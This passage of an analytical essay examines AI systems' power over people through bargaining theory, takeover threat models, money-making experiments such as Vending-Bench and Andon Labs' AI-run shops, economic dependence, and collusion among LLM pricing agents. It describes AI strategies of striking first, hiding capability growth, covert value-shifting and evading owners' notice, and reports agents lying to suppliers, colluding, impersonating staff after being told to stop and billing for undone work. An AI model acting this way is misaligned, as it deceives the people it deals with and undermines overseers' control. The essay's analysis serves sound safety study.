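If they fight now, the system can expect 600 − 10 − 16 = 574, and people can expect 400 − 10 − 24 = 366. Both would therefore gain from a promise to split the total 600 to 400. But next year the system could expect 843 of the remaining 900 by fighting, so it would have no reason to leave people more than 57. Even if it gave them all of this year's 100, they would get at most 157 in total, so they do better to fight now for an expected 366.

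In this example people attack first. The system may be willing to trade this year, but it can see that people have reason to shut it down, which gives it reason to strike before they do or to hide how fast it is improving. So the commitment problem can lead to force even when both sides would prefer peace.

Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several apparently different commitment problems, including preventive wars like this one. Goldstein thinks AI is likely to produce such shifts, because developers keep adding data and computing power, abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may come to improve themselves. Some of the things people and AI systems would most want to bargain over would also change the balance of power. If a system agrees to keep an off-switch, it becomes weaker, and if people let it improve itself, it becomes stronger, so either concession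 invites further demands. Goldstein suggests capping increases in capability, which would at least give the two sides time to adjust.

Powell describes another motive for war that doesn't depend on a shift in power. Peace uses up resources if each side must permanently guard against the other, and a state may decide that removing the threat would take fewer resources. In the earlier example, a system with a peaceful share of 50 and a 60 per cent chance of success prefers peace, because force is worth only 34. If it has to use 20 of its 50 to protect itself from shutdown, peace is worth 30 and it prefers force.

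### When conquest could pay again

The belief that war is unprofitable is fairly modern. In farming societies most wealth came from land, and investment in roads or irrigation produced modest gains. A state that wanted to be much richer usually had to take more land, as Rome did around the Mediterranean. With industrialization, factories and skilled workers became worth more than the land they stood on, and an invading army tended to destroy them.

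An AI system might reverse the change. If it can rebuild a wrecked power station quickly and copy its best engineers as often as it likes, war destroys much less of what it values. It may care mainly about land, energy and raw materials, which survive. Backup copies elsewhere could also make defeat less serious.

Suppose this reduces what the system loses by using force from 10 to 2, and what it loses in addition if it fails from 40 to 5. At a 60 per cent chance of success, force is now worth 60 − 2 − 2 = 56, up from 34. The system would now reject a peaceful share of 50 that it would have accepted before, even though its chance of winning is the same.

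How soon this matters depends on the physical economy. Software is already easy to copy, but chip factories aren't, and a war would damage any supplies that AI systems still need people to produce. Cotra and Lee disagree about how long AI systems will depend on people in this way, and therefore about how long that dependence will help keep the peace.

### A small share now

*Partial value takeover without world takeover* describes an option between obedience and conquest, in which an AI system shifts human values towards its own. If a system wanted there to be red vertical stripes near the letter X, for example, it could pretend to have ordinary tastes and wait for a slim chance to remake the world. Or it could design a flag with an X and stripes on it, popularise an emoji or invent some slang. If it talked to billions of people a day, it could also spread its values by treating them as normal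 in passing. Human tastes change a great deal anyway, so a little pressure might have a large effect.

The post claims that taking over 1 per cent of the world might bring about 1 per cent of the future in expectation, with no special bonus for taking all of it. Taking a small share is therefore much better than force for a system that would probably lose a fight. At a 10 per cent chance of success, force is worth −36, which is less than any positive share. The claim is weaker over the long run, because an early 1 per cent may be worth nothing if some other party eventually takes everything, although the post replies that the eventual winner might be the system itself.

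This strategy would be much more visible than waiting in secret for a chance to seize power, so if it is the natural choice for systems of middling power, people should see many attempts to change human values before any attempt at takeover. They might then have time to respond. But their response could make this warning unreliable. Developers would train their systems out of any odd enthusiasm they noticed, which might leave only systems with no such enthusiasm and systems that spread theirs too subtly for anyone to notice. A system could also use this strategy first to gain an audience and an income, then use both to help it seize power later.

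### What peaceful conduct shows

Three AI systems could each trade honestly for a year for different reasons. One respects people and would never rob them. Another would rob them if it expected to gain by it, but at present it doesn't. The third already plans to rob them and is waiting for a better chance of success. If all three would be unlikely to succeed by force, their records may look identical.

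A clean record is weak evidence about what a system would do if it became much stronger. Suppose an observer thinks a system is equally likely to be trustworthy or biding its time. A trustworthy system would get through a year without an incident 99 per cent of the time, and one biding its time would do so 97 per cent of the time, because it has little to gain from acting early. After a year without an incident, the observer should be only about 50.5 per cent confident that the system is trustworthy.

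The observer would learn far more if the system had passed up a real opportunity. If a system biding its time would have seized that opportunity four times in five, the observer's confidence should rise to about 83 per cent. Real opportunities are dangerous to offer, so in practice developers would have to stage them, and a system that recognises a staged opportunity has no reason to take it. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments suggesting that models may hide misaligned goals during safety evaluations.

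An AI system's peaceful conduct is better evidence about the near future than about the distant future. It suggests that, on present terms and with its present abilities, the system either doesn't want to use force or doesn't find it worthwhile. That may be enough for a firm deciding whether to renew a one-year contract, but not for a government deciding whether to let the system run the electricity grid for twenty years, because that decision would itself change the system's chance of succeeding by force.

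## Whether an AI can earn, keep and spend money

An AI system that wants to buy a copper mine rather than seize it has to earn enough money, stop anyone from taking that money away, and find people who will sell to it. Spending is the easiest of these for current systems. They can earn a little with help, and they legally own nothing.

### Earning in a simulation

The best-known test of whether a model can make money is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a start-up that studies AI systems by giving them businesses to run. The model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day for its site. It finds suppliers on the internet, orders from them by email, moves the goods from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the price, the season, the weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, others go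 out of business, and customers write to demand refunds. A model that fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. Otherwise its score is the money in its account at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

Every model failed the first version of the test in late 2024. According to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, a French report on the company, the best of them emailed the FBI about a financial cybercrime in progress and declared its business metaphysically impossible. Later models failed in more ordinary ways. GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel*, paying one that had already closed down and buying soda at $2.40 a can.

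By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times the leading model's average. The best score has risen by roughly $822 a month. At that rate it would reach the human estimate in just under five years, though there is no particular reason to expect the rate to stay constant.

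GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into 31 times as much, but it might not be able to do the same with $1 million, because one vending machine can use only so much stock. Most of the profit is better described as pay for a year's work than as a return on capital, and this distinction greatly affects how rich a system could become.

Some models also make money in ways that would be illegal outside a simulation. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that when three models ran competing vending machines, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the others and soon sold below it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor and planned to gain market power by making a rival depend on it for stock.

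### Earning in real shops

In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic had Claudius, a version of Anthropic's model Claude, run a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment they called Project Vend. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Claudius lost money at first, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let the staff talk it into steep discounts. Anthropic reported that Claudius also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online.

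Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven such machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. They had made more than $14,000 in sales but no meaningful profit, even though people intervened regularly. By the end of 2025, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion*, leading models could run a machine at a profit. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the models, because the second phase of Project Vend introduced a new model, better tools and a division of roles all at once, according to a summary by the software firm IntuitionLabs.

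Whether an AI can keep its money also depends on its customers. In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* let Claude run a kiosk in its newsroom with $1,000. Futurism reports that it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters had set out to manipulate it into giving away its stock. An agent with a large fortune would attract people much more determined to manipulate it.

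Andon Labs then tried businesses with rent and wages to pay. Andon Market, a shop in an expensive part of San Francisco that sells candles, books and snacks, opened in April 2026. It was run by Luna, an agent also based on Claude. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 to spend. The shop lost $13,000 in its first weeks, and Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* put the loss at $62,000 after four months. The Ukrainian report *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, from bzh.life, gives Luna's estimate that the shop had to make about $500 a day to break even. If Luna meant $500 in sales, the estimate was optimistic, because the rent alone comes to about $250 a day.

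Luna's mistakes were mostly failures of memory and common sense. NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees* reports that it ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. It also forgot to schedule anyone to work, so the shop closed for three days.

Andon Café in Stockholm had similar trouble under Mona, an agent that ran on Google's Gemini. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that the café made over $5,700 in sales in its first few weeks and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget. Gemini lost $6,000 before Andon Labs replaced it with a GPT model, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment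 and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*.

None of these agents worked alone. People at Andon Labs signed Luna's lease and read its messages. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, Luna wrote that it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards without asking anyone, but had gone to its human board when a checkout tool broke. It told Sherwood News that it also asked the board to approve large purchases and changes to the opening hours.

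In September 2026 Andon Labs launched Pion, a system that gives other people's agents what Luna had, including email, a telephone, banking and a web browser. It began as a research preview with a waiting list.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* then asked models to invent businesses and run them in the real world. By December 2026 it listed fifteen businesses, including a same-day printing service for funeral programmes. All fifteen had lost money, and together they had made twelve sales. On average, OpenAI's five businesses lost $89 each, Anthropic's five lost $203 and Google's five lost $256. Anthropic's made eleven of the twelve sales, and OpenAI's made none. According to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), an AI-written summary, each model started with $1,000 and had 77 hours.

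A similar trial by another group had worse results. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models had $300 each, a computer, and 72 hours to make as much money as possible, but they made nothing. Most of them were idle for most of the time, one for over 40 hours without a break. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs had to cancel the invoices. If anyone had paid, the model's first earnings would have come from manipulation rather than trade. The seven agents also cost about $2,800 to run, nearly eight times what they spent on everything else.

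These trials are weak evidence about what AI systems could earn in general. Few businesses make a profit in three days, and a person might also lose money selling candles on an expensive street. Language models may also be poorly suited to shopkeeping. Businesses already pay for the programming and writing that models do, although the money goes to the company that provides the model. Those payments are probably a better guide to models' earning power than the shops are.

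### Who owns what an AI earns

Andon Market's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and gives Luna's title as "Owner". When Sherwood News asked, Luna said that Andon Labs owned the whole shop and that Luna received no pay.

Luna's second answer is legally correct. Only a legal person can own property, meaning a human being or an organisation that the law treats as a person, such as a company. An AI system is neither, so what it earns belongs to whoever operates it or has a contract for its work. Courts are likely to hold that person or organisation responsible for its mistakes too. *Principals* (D'Souza, 2026) describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a man that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and made the airline pay.

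D'Souza, who founded an AI company, thinks the economy will need AI systems that can answer for their own actions. Some American states have moved in the opposite direction. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and features of the environment. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids its public bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by stopping AI systems from owning property, including money in financial accounts, and from serving as company directors or managers.

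An AI system that cannot own property may still be able to hold some in practice, most simply through a bank account in someone else's name. American banks have to identify their customers, and for a company they generally have to identify the people who own or control it. Naïve's *Naive*, an advertisement for AI "employees", says that each has its own bank account. Each may well have an account that nobody else uses, but the bank's customer is still a person or a company, who can close the account.

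A company might better conceal an AI's control of money. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law might already let software control a company with no human owners. Someone would set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that binds it to follow the software's decisions, and then resign as its only member. The software would then run the company, which would own the money. Other lawyers doubt that this would work, partly because many states dissolve a company that has no members unless it finds a new one in time. A court could also refuse to recognize such an obvious workaround.

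Cryptocurrency relies on the law much less. Whoever has a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can move the money in it. A person or a program can create a wallet without showing identification. Sci-Tech Today's *AI Agent Spins Up Fully Onchain Company in TIBBIR* repeats a claim that an AI agent has set up a company and manages its funds with no human involved. The claim comes from a promotional post by people with an interest in the associated token, so it is not good evidence that an agent has done this, though the technology doesn't rule it out.

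But whoever controls the computer that stores a key can copy the key and take the money, and an AI system cannot sue the thief. The system also has to buy computing, usually from a company that could switch it off. To turn a large sum into dollars, it will probably need an exchange that asks who the customer is.

### Deciding how someone else's money is spent

These obstacles to ownership limit an AI system's power less than they might seem to, because a system can control money it doesn't own. A pension fund's manager may decide where billions of dollars go without owning any of them. Luna had similar control over much of its $100,000. A system that aims to mine copper may do as well by directing a mining company's budget as by owning the company.

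Laws against AI personhood do little to keep an AI system from controlling money. They can prevent it from owning the money, but a human owner is still free to follow its advice. Suppose a retired dentist lets an AI system invest her savings of $2 million. At first she reads its reasons for each trade, but after three good years she just approves the trades with a tap on her phone. By then the system is making nearly all the decisions about money that she still legally owns.

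An owner's attention limits what an AI system can do with money she has delegated to it, even if she never uses her right to take the money back. She would notice, for example, if the system bought a disused mine or gave half the money to a senator. A system that owned its money outright would not have to keep anyone happy. Delegated money is therefore almost as useful to the system as its own for goals the owner shares. For goals she would object to, it is useful only as far as the system can hide what it is doing or persuade her to agree.

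### Paying people to do things

Money gives power over people when they do for pay what they would not otherwise have done. By this measure, Luna already has a little power over its staff. It advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two people. It also found painters through the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by phone and paid them. According to bzh.life, Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. When one applicant remarked that Luna's camera seemed to be off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face.

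Luna has been a lenient employer. Entrepreneur reports that it approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop, and responded to 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". It dismissed a worker in August 2026 for being late to 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that it had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and people had to remind it. Kaia Rivera, who opens the shop each morning, said she has to "boss the boss" more than usual.

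Andon Labs legally employs the workers and handles their pay if Luna cancels a shift. The shop is therefore good evidence that people will take orders from an AI manager when their employer is a company they can sue, but much weaker evidence that they would work for an AI system if there were no such company.

A system might get round this by letting people think they are dealing with a human. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona wrote to alcohol licensing officials in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that they would reply faster to a person. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name.

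An AI system could also hire people for single jobs. RentAHuman, a website that the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched in February 2026, lets AI agents pay people for physical tasks, such as collecting a parcel or photographing a building. Many more people have signed up than there are jobs. Reece Rogers, a reporter for *Wired*, joined soon after the launch and earned nothing. Most of the offers he found were meant to promote AI start-ups, including one to deliver flowers to Anthropic's office that turned out to be a marketing stunt. People who use an agent to promote their company are hiring through software, which is different from an AI system hiring for purposes of its own.

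Even so, the site shows how little a hired person may know about the purpose of their work. Someone who photographs a substation for twenty dollars has no reason to ask what the photograph is for. An AI system could split a large project into many such errands and get people to help with something that none of them would have agreed to if they had known the whole plan. Running a mine this way would be much harder, because a mine needs the same skilled people every day, and they would want to know who was paying them.

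### Paying for political influence

Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues argue in *AI Deception* (2023) that AI systems with economic power could use it as rich people and companies have done, to lobby politicians and to give them and the public a misleading selection of information. An AI system that wanted a mining licence, for example, might mislead people with accurate figures by paying for ten studies of the mine's effect on the local water and publishing only the three that found no effect.

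Money seems to buy at least some access to politicians. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings between its members and their representatives. Each request described the members, at random, as either local constituents or local campaign donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they thought they would be meeting donors. It is much harder to measure how often money changes what a politician does, such as how they vote.

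In the United States, an AI system could not lawfully donate to a candidate in its own name, or through a person, since the law forbids donations in the name of another. But a company may hire lobbyists and spend unlimited amounts on political advertising that it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. An AI system that controlled a company's budget could therefore do both, as long as the company's human officers signed the forms. There seems to be no documented case of an AI system doing this for its own ends. If it happened, the lobbying records would name the company as the client and wouldn't mention the AI.

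### How long it would take to get rich

How much influence a system could buy depends on how rich it could become. Suppose one starts with $1 million and reinvests everything it makes. The *Global Wealth Report 2023*, by Credit Suisse and UBS, put the world's private wealth at $454 trillion at the end of 2022. Three years of growth at 3 per cent brings that close to $500 trillion. If the system wants 1 per cent of the total, it needs $5 trillion at today's level, which is 5 million times what it has, and the target grows every year. With an annual return of r, it gets there after t years, where

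1,000,000 × (1 + r)^t = 5,000,000,000,000 × 1.03^t

and therefore

t = ln(5,000,000) / ln((1 + r) / 1.03)

The same calculation for a system that starts with $1 billion replaces 5,000,000 with 5,000.

| Annual return | Years from $1 million | Years from $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 235 | 130 |
| 20% | 101 | 56 |
| 30% | 66 | 37 |
| 100% | 23 | 13 |

Berkshire Hathaway, the investor Warren Buffett's company, gained about 20 per cent a year for its shareholders between 1965 and 2024, one of the best long records in history. A system that matched this would need a century to reach the target. To reach it in 66 years, the system would have to earn about 30 per cent every year, even once it was investing trillions. High returns are easiest on small sums, as with the $500 vending business, because a large investor runs out of good opportunities and its own trades move prices against it. A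 constant return of 100 per cent a year is therefore hard to imagine unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster, in which case the target would also grow by more than 3 per cent a year.

Slow, lawful accumulation by a single system therefore seems an unlikely route to control of the world, at least without very high returns. It would also give people a long time to respond. At an annual return of 30 per cent, the system would become a billionaire after about 26 years and would need another 40 to reach its target. Throughout that time it would have to keep its money despite taxes, lawsuits and changes in the law, and it would have to keep the same goals. Andon Labs replaced the model that ran its café within months. A series of models would count as a single agent accumulating wealth only if each new model shared the old one's goals.

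A system could gain considerable power well before it owned 1 per cent of the world's assets. A few billion dollars would buy a mine and many meetings with officials. The calculation is a reason to doubt that a system could gradually buy the world, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could gradually buy a town or an industry.

Many AI systems could also gain a large share of the world's wealth faster than one could. Ten thousand systems with $1 million each would start with $10 billion, and if that grew by 30 per cent a year, they would together hold 1 per cent of the world's wealth after about 27 years. But they would compete for the same opportunities, which would lower their returns. Their joint share would give none of them much power unless they wanted similar things or could agree on how to use it. Copies of one model might meet that condition more easily than ten thousand human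 millionaires.

An AI system could gain control of money much faster still by managing it for other people, because it wouldn't have to wait for its own money to grow. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, opened in 1988 and now manages more than $10 trillion, over twice the system's target, and nearly all of it belongs to other people. Suppose an AI system manages $1 billion this year and attracts enough new clients to triple the total every year. It would control 1 per cent of the world's wealth in about eight years, even if its investments did no better than anyone else's. Its clients could limit what it may do with their money, as BlackRock's do, but they would have to be able to tell whether it was staying within those limits.

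An experiment at Anthropic suggests that people could find it difficult to tell how well an AI agent trades for them. *Andon Labs lance Pion* describes a marketplace in which Claude bought and sold second-hand goods for 69 employees, using real money and negotiating without human involvement. It completed 186 deals worth about $4,000. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, and some agents did clearly better than others for the people they represented, but those people could not tell the difference.

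## How dependence on an AI becomes leverage

An AI system can have power over people without being rich. It may be enough that it supplies something they need and would have trouble getting elsewhere.

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson argued that A's power over B is equal to B's dependence on A:

P_AB = D_BA

One party, B, depends more on another, A, when B badly wants what A supplies and can't easily get it from someone else. For example, a home builder who needs a loan depends heavily on the lender if he badly wants the house, but less if others would lend to him. The trouble and expense of switching lenders also increase his dependence.

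Emerson treats power as a property of a relationship rather than of one party. An AI service that a hospital can't do without may have no power over a school that uses it to write newsletters. He also treats power as a potential, which becomes visible only when one party demands something the other would rather refuse. A supplier could therefore have a great deal of leverage for years without anyone, even the supplier, noticing it.

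### What a hospital would concede

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI service to read scans and schedule operations. After paying the fee, the group gets $10 million a year of value from the service. The next best service would give it $8 million a year, but switching would cost $3 million for moving records and retraining staff. The contract has just run out, and the supplier says it will renew only if the group hands over its patients' scans as training data.

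If the hospital refuses and loses the service for a year, it loses

10 − (8 − 3) = $5 million

That is the most it would concede to avoid being cut off for a year. If switching cost only $0.5 million, the cap would be 10 − (8 − 0.5) = $2.5 million, so the supplier would have half the leverage even though the service was just as good.

Cheap switching matters less over a longer period, because the hospital pays to switch only once but loses $2 million every year by using a worse service. A five-year cut-off would cost it $13 million with expensive switching and $10.5 million with cheap switching. These figures assume that it can switch overnight. If it had to go six months without any service, it would lose another $4 million, which would raise the one-year cap from $5 million to $9 million.

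The cap applies to the hospital's loss from a concession, which may be very different from the supplier's gain. The hospital would lose almost nothing if its director wrote to the health minister opposing a new law on AI, but the supplier might value that letter more than the scans. So even modest leverage could get the supplier something important.

Emerson lists four ways to correct an imbalance of this kind. The hospital could reduce its need for the service, such as by having its own radiologists read some scans. It could keep a second service ready. It could give the supplier more reason to value the relationship, for instance by lending its name if it is famous. Or it could join with other hospitals, so that the supplier could not replace it with another customer.

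Keeping a second service ready insures the hospital against demands from its main supplier. Suppose the second service costs $300,000 a year and reduces the cost of switching from $3 million to $0.5 million. It then saves the hospital up to $2.5 million if the supplier makes a demand, so it is worth buying if the chance of a demand large enough to produce the full saving is above 12 per cent a year. A finance director looking for savings may still cancel it after a few years without a demand.

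Emerson distinguishes these corrections from what he calls *cost reduction*, in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. Staff who once objected to sharing scans may come to consider it normal. They would feel less pressure, but the hospital would be just as dependent, and the supplier could ask for something else next year.

### Whether the supplier would carry out the threat

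The hospital has no reason to give in if it thinks the supplier is bluffing. Suppose the hospital pays $4 million a year for a service that costs the supplier $1 million to provide. The supplier would lose $3 million a year by walking away.

Emerson's rule therefore applies in both directions, and he defines a *power advantage* as the difference between the two sides' power. The hospital stands to lose 5 and the supplier 3, so the supplier's advantage is 2. Two sides that depend on each other equally can still have power over each other. Emerson compares two casual friends with Leopold and Loeb, two young men who committed a murder together in Chicago in 1924. Both relationships might be balanced, but Leopold and Loeb could each get the other to do far more than the casual friends could.

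If the supplier wants a concession worth $1 million and the hospital refuses, the supplier would lose $3 million a year by cutting it off and still not get the concession. It might do so anyway to pressure its other customers. If it has a thousand similar hospitals and a hundred of them make the same concession as a result, it gains $100 million. But the cut-off would also show every hospital how exposed it was. If forty of them left for a competitor, the supplier would lose $120 million a year.

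A smaller threat may be more believable, such as putting the hospital's scans at the back of the queue. The supplier would lose very little by doing this, and it would be hard to prove.

### Trade between countries

Economists have mostly studied this kind of leverage between countries. Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) examined how a large country could gain influence over a small one by trading with it. By the late 1930s Germany was buying more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but these made up only a small percentage of Germany's imports, so ending the trade would have hurt Bulgaria much more than Germany.

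Hirschman devised an index of how far a country concentrates its trade on a few partners. The modern version is the sum of the squares of each partner's share. A country that sells equal amounts to four partners scores 0.25, and one that sells 85 per cent to one partner and 15 per cent to another scores about 0.75. The same index would work for a hospital's reliance on its AI suppliers, as long as they don't all run on the same underlying model.

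*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) formally models how a dominant country, the *hegemon*, coerces others by threatening to withhold goods or services. The hegemon's power is the gap between what the target has if it complies and what it has if it refuses. The hegemon can widen this gap by improving its own service or by making the alternatives worse. If the hospital's supplier improved its service from $10 million to $11 million of value, the cap would rise from $5 million to $6 million. The cap would rise by the same amount if the supplier made the next best service worth $1 million less. People can therefore become more dependent on an AI system just because it gets better, and they may welcome the improvement.

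Their main example is international payments. A payment system is more useful when more banks use it, so banks have good reason to use the same one. But this leaves the alternatives small and less useful, so the country that controls the main system can do a lot of damage by excluding someone. If an AI service improved with every hospital that joined, excluding a hospital from it would be damaging for the same reason.

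Clayton and colleagues also find that power grows disproportionately as the hegemon approaches control of the whole supply. A standard formula for how buyers substitute one product for another shows why. If a supplier has a share s of what a buyer spends on some input, losing that supplier multiplies the cost of the input by

(1 − s)^(−1/(e − 1))

where e measures how easily the buyer can replace one version of the input with another. With e = 5, losing a supplier that had 95 per cent raises the cost by about 111 per cent. At 85 per cent the rise is 61 per cent, and at 75 per cent it is 41 per cent. The first ten points of diversification are therefore worth far more than the next ten. A hospital group that sends even a little of its work to a second AI service may greatly reduce its supplier's leverage, provided that the second service could take on the rest.

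Such precautions can go too far. In the simplest version of the model, every country cuts itself off completely from the hegemon's financial services, and all of them end up worse off than if coercion had been impossible. The hegemon also loses, because it has no power over countries that have left. It may therefore gain by binding itself to rules that limit its threats, since other countries will then accept more dependence on it. For the same reason, an AI supplier might offer customers a long contract under which it would pay heavy penalties for cutting them off. The contract would protect customers while it lasted, but those who relied on it might let their alternatives decay.

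In an earlier paper, *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger trace a hegemon's power to its ability to coordinate threats across separate economic relationships. A company that supplied the hospital's scan-reading, payroll and telephone systems could threaten to withdraw all three unless the hospital met a single demand. An AI model might be able to make the same threat even if the hospital bought the three services from different companies, because those companies might all have built their services on that model.

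### The IMF and the Belt and Road

The parallel Bales mentions with the Bretton Woods institutions works fairly well for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble, often when nobody else will lend on terms they can afford, and attaches conditions such as cuts in public spending. If the alternative is default, a government may accept conditions it would otherwise refuse.

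But the IMF acts at the direction of its member governments, whose votes depend largely on their financial contributions. The United States has about a sixth of the votes, and the most important decisions require 85 per cent, so it can block them alone. A government that complies with the IMF's conditions may really be giving in to the IMF's largest members.

The Belt and Road is a more doubtful example. In a 2017 article that Bales cites, the strategist Brahma Chellaney accused China of "debt-trap diplomacy", or lending poor countries more than they can repay and using the debt to get assets or political favours. The usual example is the port of Hambantota in Sri Lanka. Chinese loans paid for the port, and a Chinese company took it over on a 99-year lease in 2017.

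Several researchers dispute this account. In *Debunking the Myth of 'Debt-trap Diplomacy'* (2020), Lee Jones and Shahar Hameiri argue that Sri Lanka's own politicians pushed for the port, and that the country's debt crisis came mainly from borrowing on international capital markets. Sri Lanka used the Chinese company's payment of about $1.1 billion for the lease to strengthen its foreign reserves, and it still owed the original loans. Deborah Brautigam and colleagues studied Chinese debt relief in Africa and found no case in which China had seized an asset because a government failed to pay.

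This research undermines the claim that China planned to trap Sri Lanka. But Sri Lanka was still in a weak position when it signed the lease, because it badly needed dollars and had few other ways to get them. Similarly, the fact that a company's customers can't leave isn't evidence that the company planned to trap them, but a supplier can exploit dependence that it did nothing to create.

Debt also differs from dependence on a service because a lender has already handed over the money and can't easily take it back if a government refuses to repay. An AI supplier like the hospital's provides its service day by day and, like a gas company, can cut it off at any time.

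### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

A customer also loses its outside option if every other supplier becomes expensive. If the next best service raised its fee by $1 million, that service would be worth $7 million to the hospital instead of $8 million, and the most the hospital would concede would rise from $5 million to $6 million. Companies usually break the law if they agree to keep prices high, but pricing software might keep them high without any agreement.

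In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs in a simulated market learned to charge more than the competitive price. When a competitor undercut them, the programs punished it by lowering their own prices for a while. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes a study of German petrol stations, which found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

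In 2024 Sara Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the language model GPT-4. Two copies of the model set prices for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no way to talk to each other (Garra, 2026, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*). Prices rose well above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues then reset some runs to an earlier point and added a worry about price wars to one seller's notes. Prices rose further, which suggests that such worries help cause the high prices.

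Garra's own experiment, which used the cheaper model DeepSeek-V3.1, produced a weaker effect. With one set of instructions, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 per cent ended above the price a monopolist would charge. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price can win more customers, only 29 per cent ended above the competitive price.

Most of these experiments used identical sellers, which real markets rarely have. Lee put four sellers in one market and ran them on cheap versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, in different combinations. The competitive price was 1.33, at which each seller would earn about 0.08 per round. At the monopoly price of 2.05 each would earn 0.20. The temptation to cheat was large, because a seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34. Lee measured collusion by how much of the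 possible extra profit the sellers captured:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Four Claude sellers captured 79 per cent of it, four Gemini sellers 72 per cent and four DeepSeek sellers 24 per cent. Four GPT sellers captured none, but their customers did not benefit, because the sellers' prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers stopped buying.

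Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Two Gemini sellers and two Claude sellers captured 92 per cent of the extra profit, more than either model did alone, while a market with one seller of each kind captured only 2 per cent. Gemini tended to set a high price that the others slightly undercut, so it raised prices more than Claude or DeepSeek did but earned less from the increase.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) also varied how patient the sellers were. Patient sellers maximised profit over a long period, while short-sighted ones prioritised immediate profit.

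| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Collusion among these agents was easy to disrupt, but a difference in model size did not disrupt it because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. Three sellers also raised prices more than two did, so adding one competitor may not help.

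The way a company sets up its pricing agent also matters. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested agents in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents could keep prices high if they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round. When both agents saw only a summary and chose a range of prices to use over the next 25 rounds, their prices moved towards the competitive level. A regulator who inspected only the model and its instructions could miss the effect of this setup.

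These results come from small simulated markets, where new competitors usually can't enter and buyers can't bargain. When Garra added a seller that set prices at random, prices fell below the competitive benchmark. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices less, but charging the agents for expected legal damages brought prices close to the competitive level.

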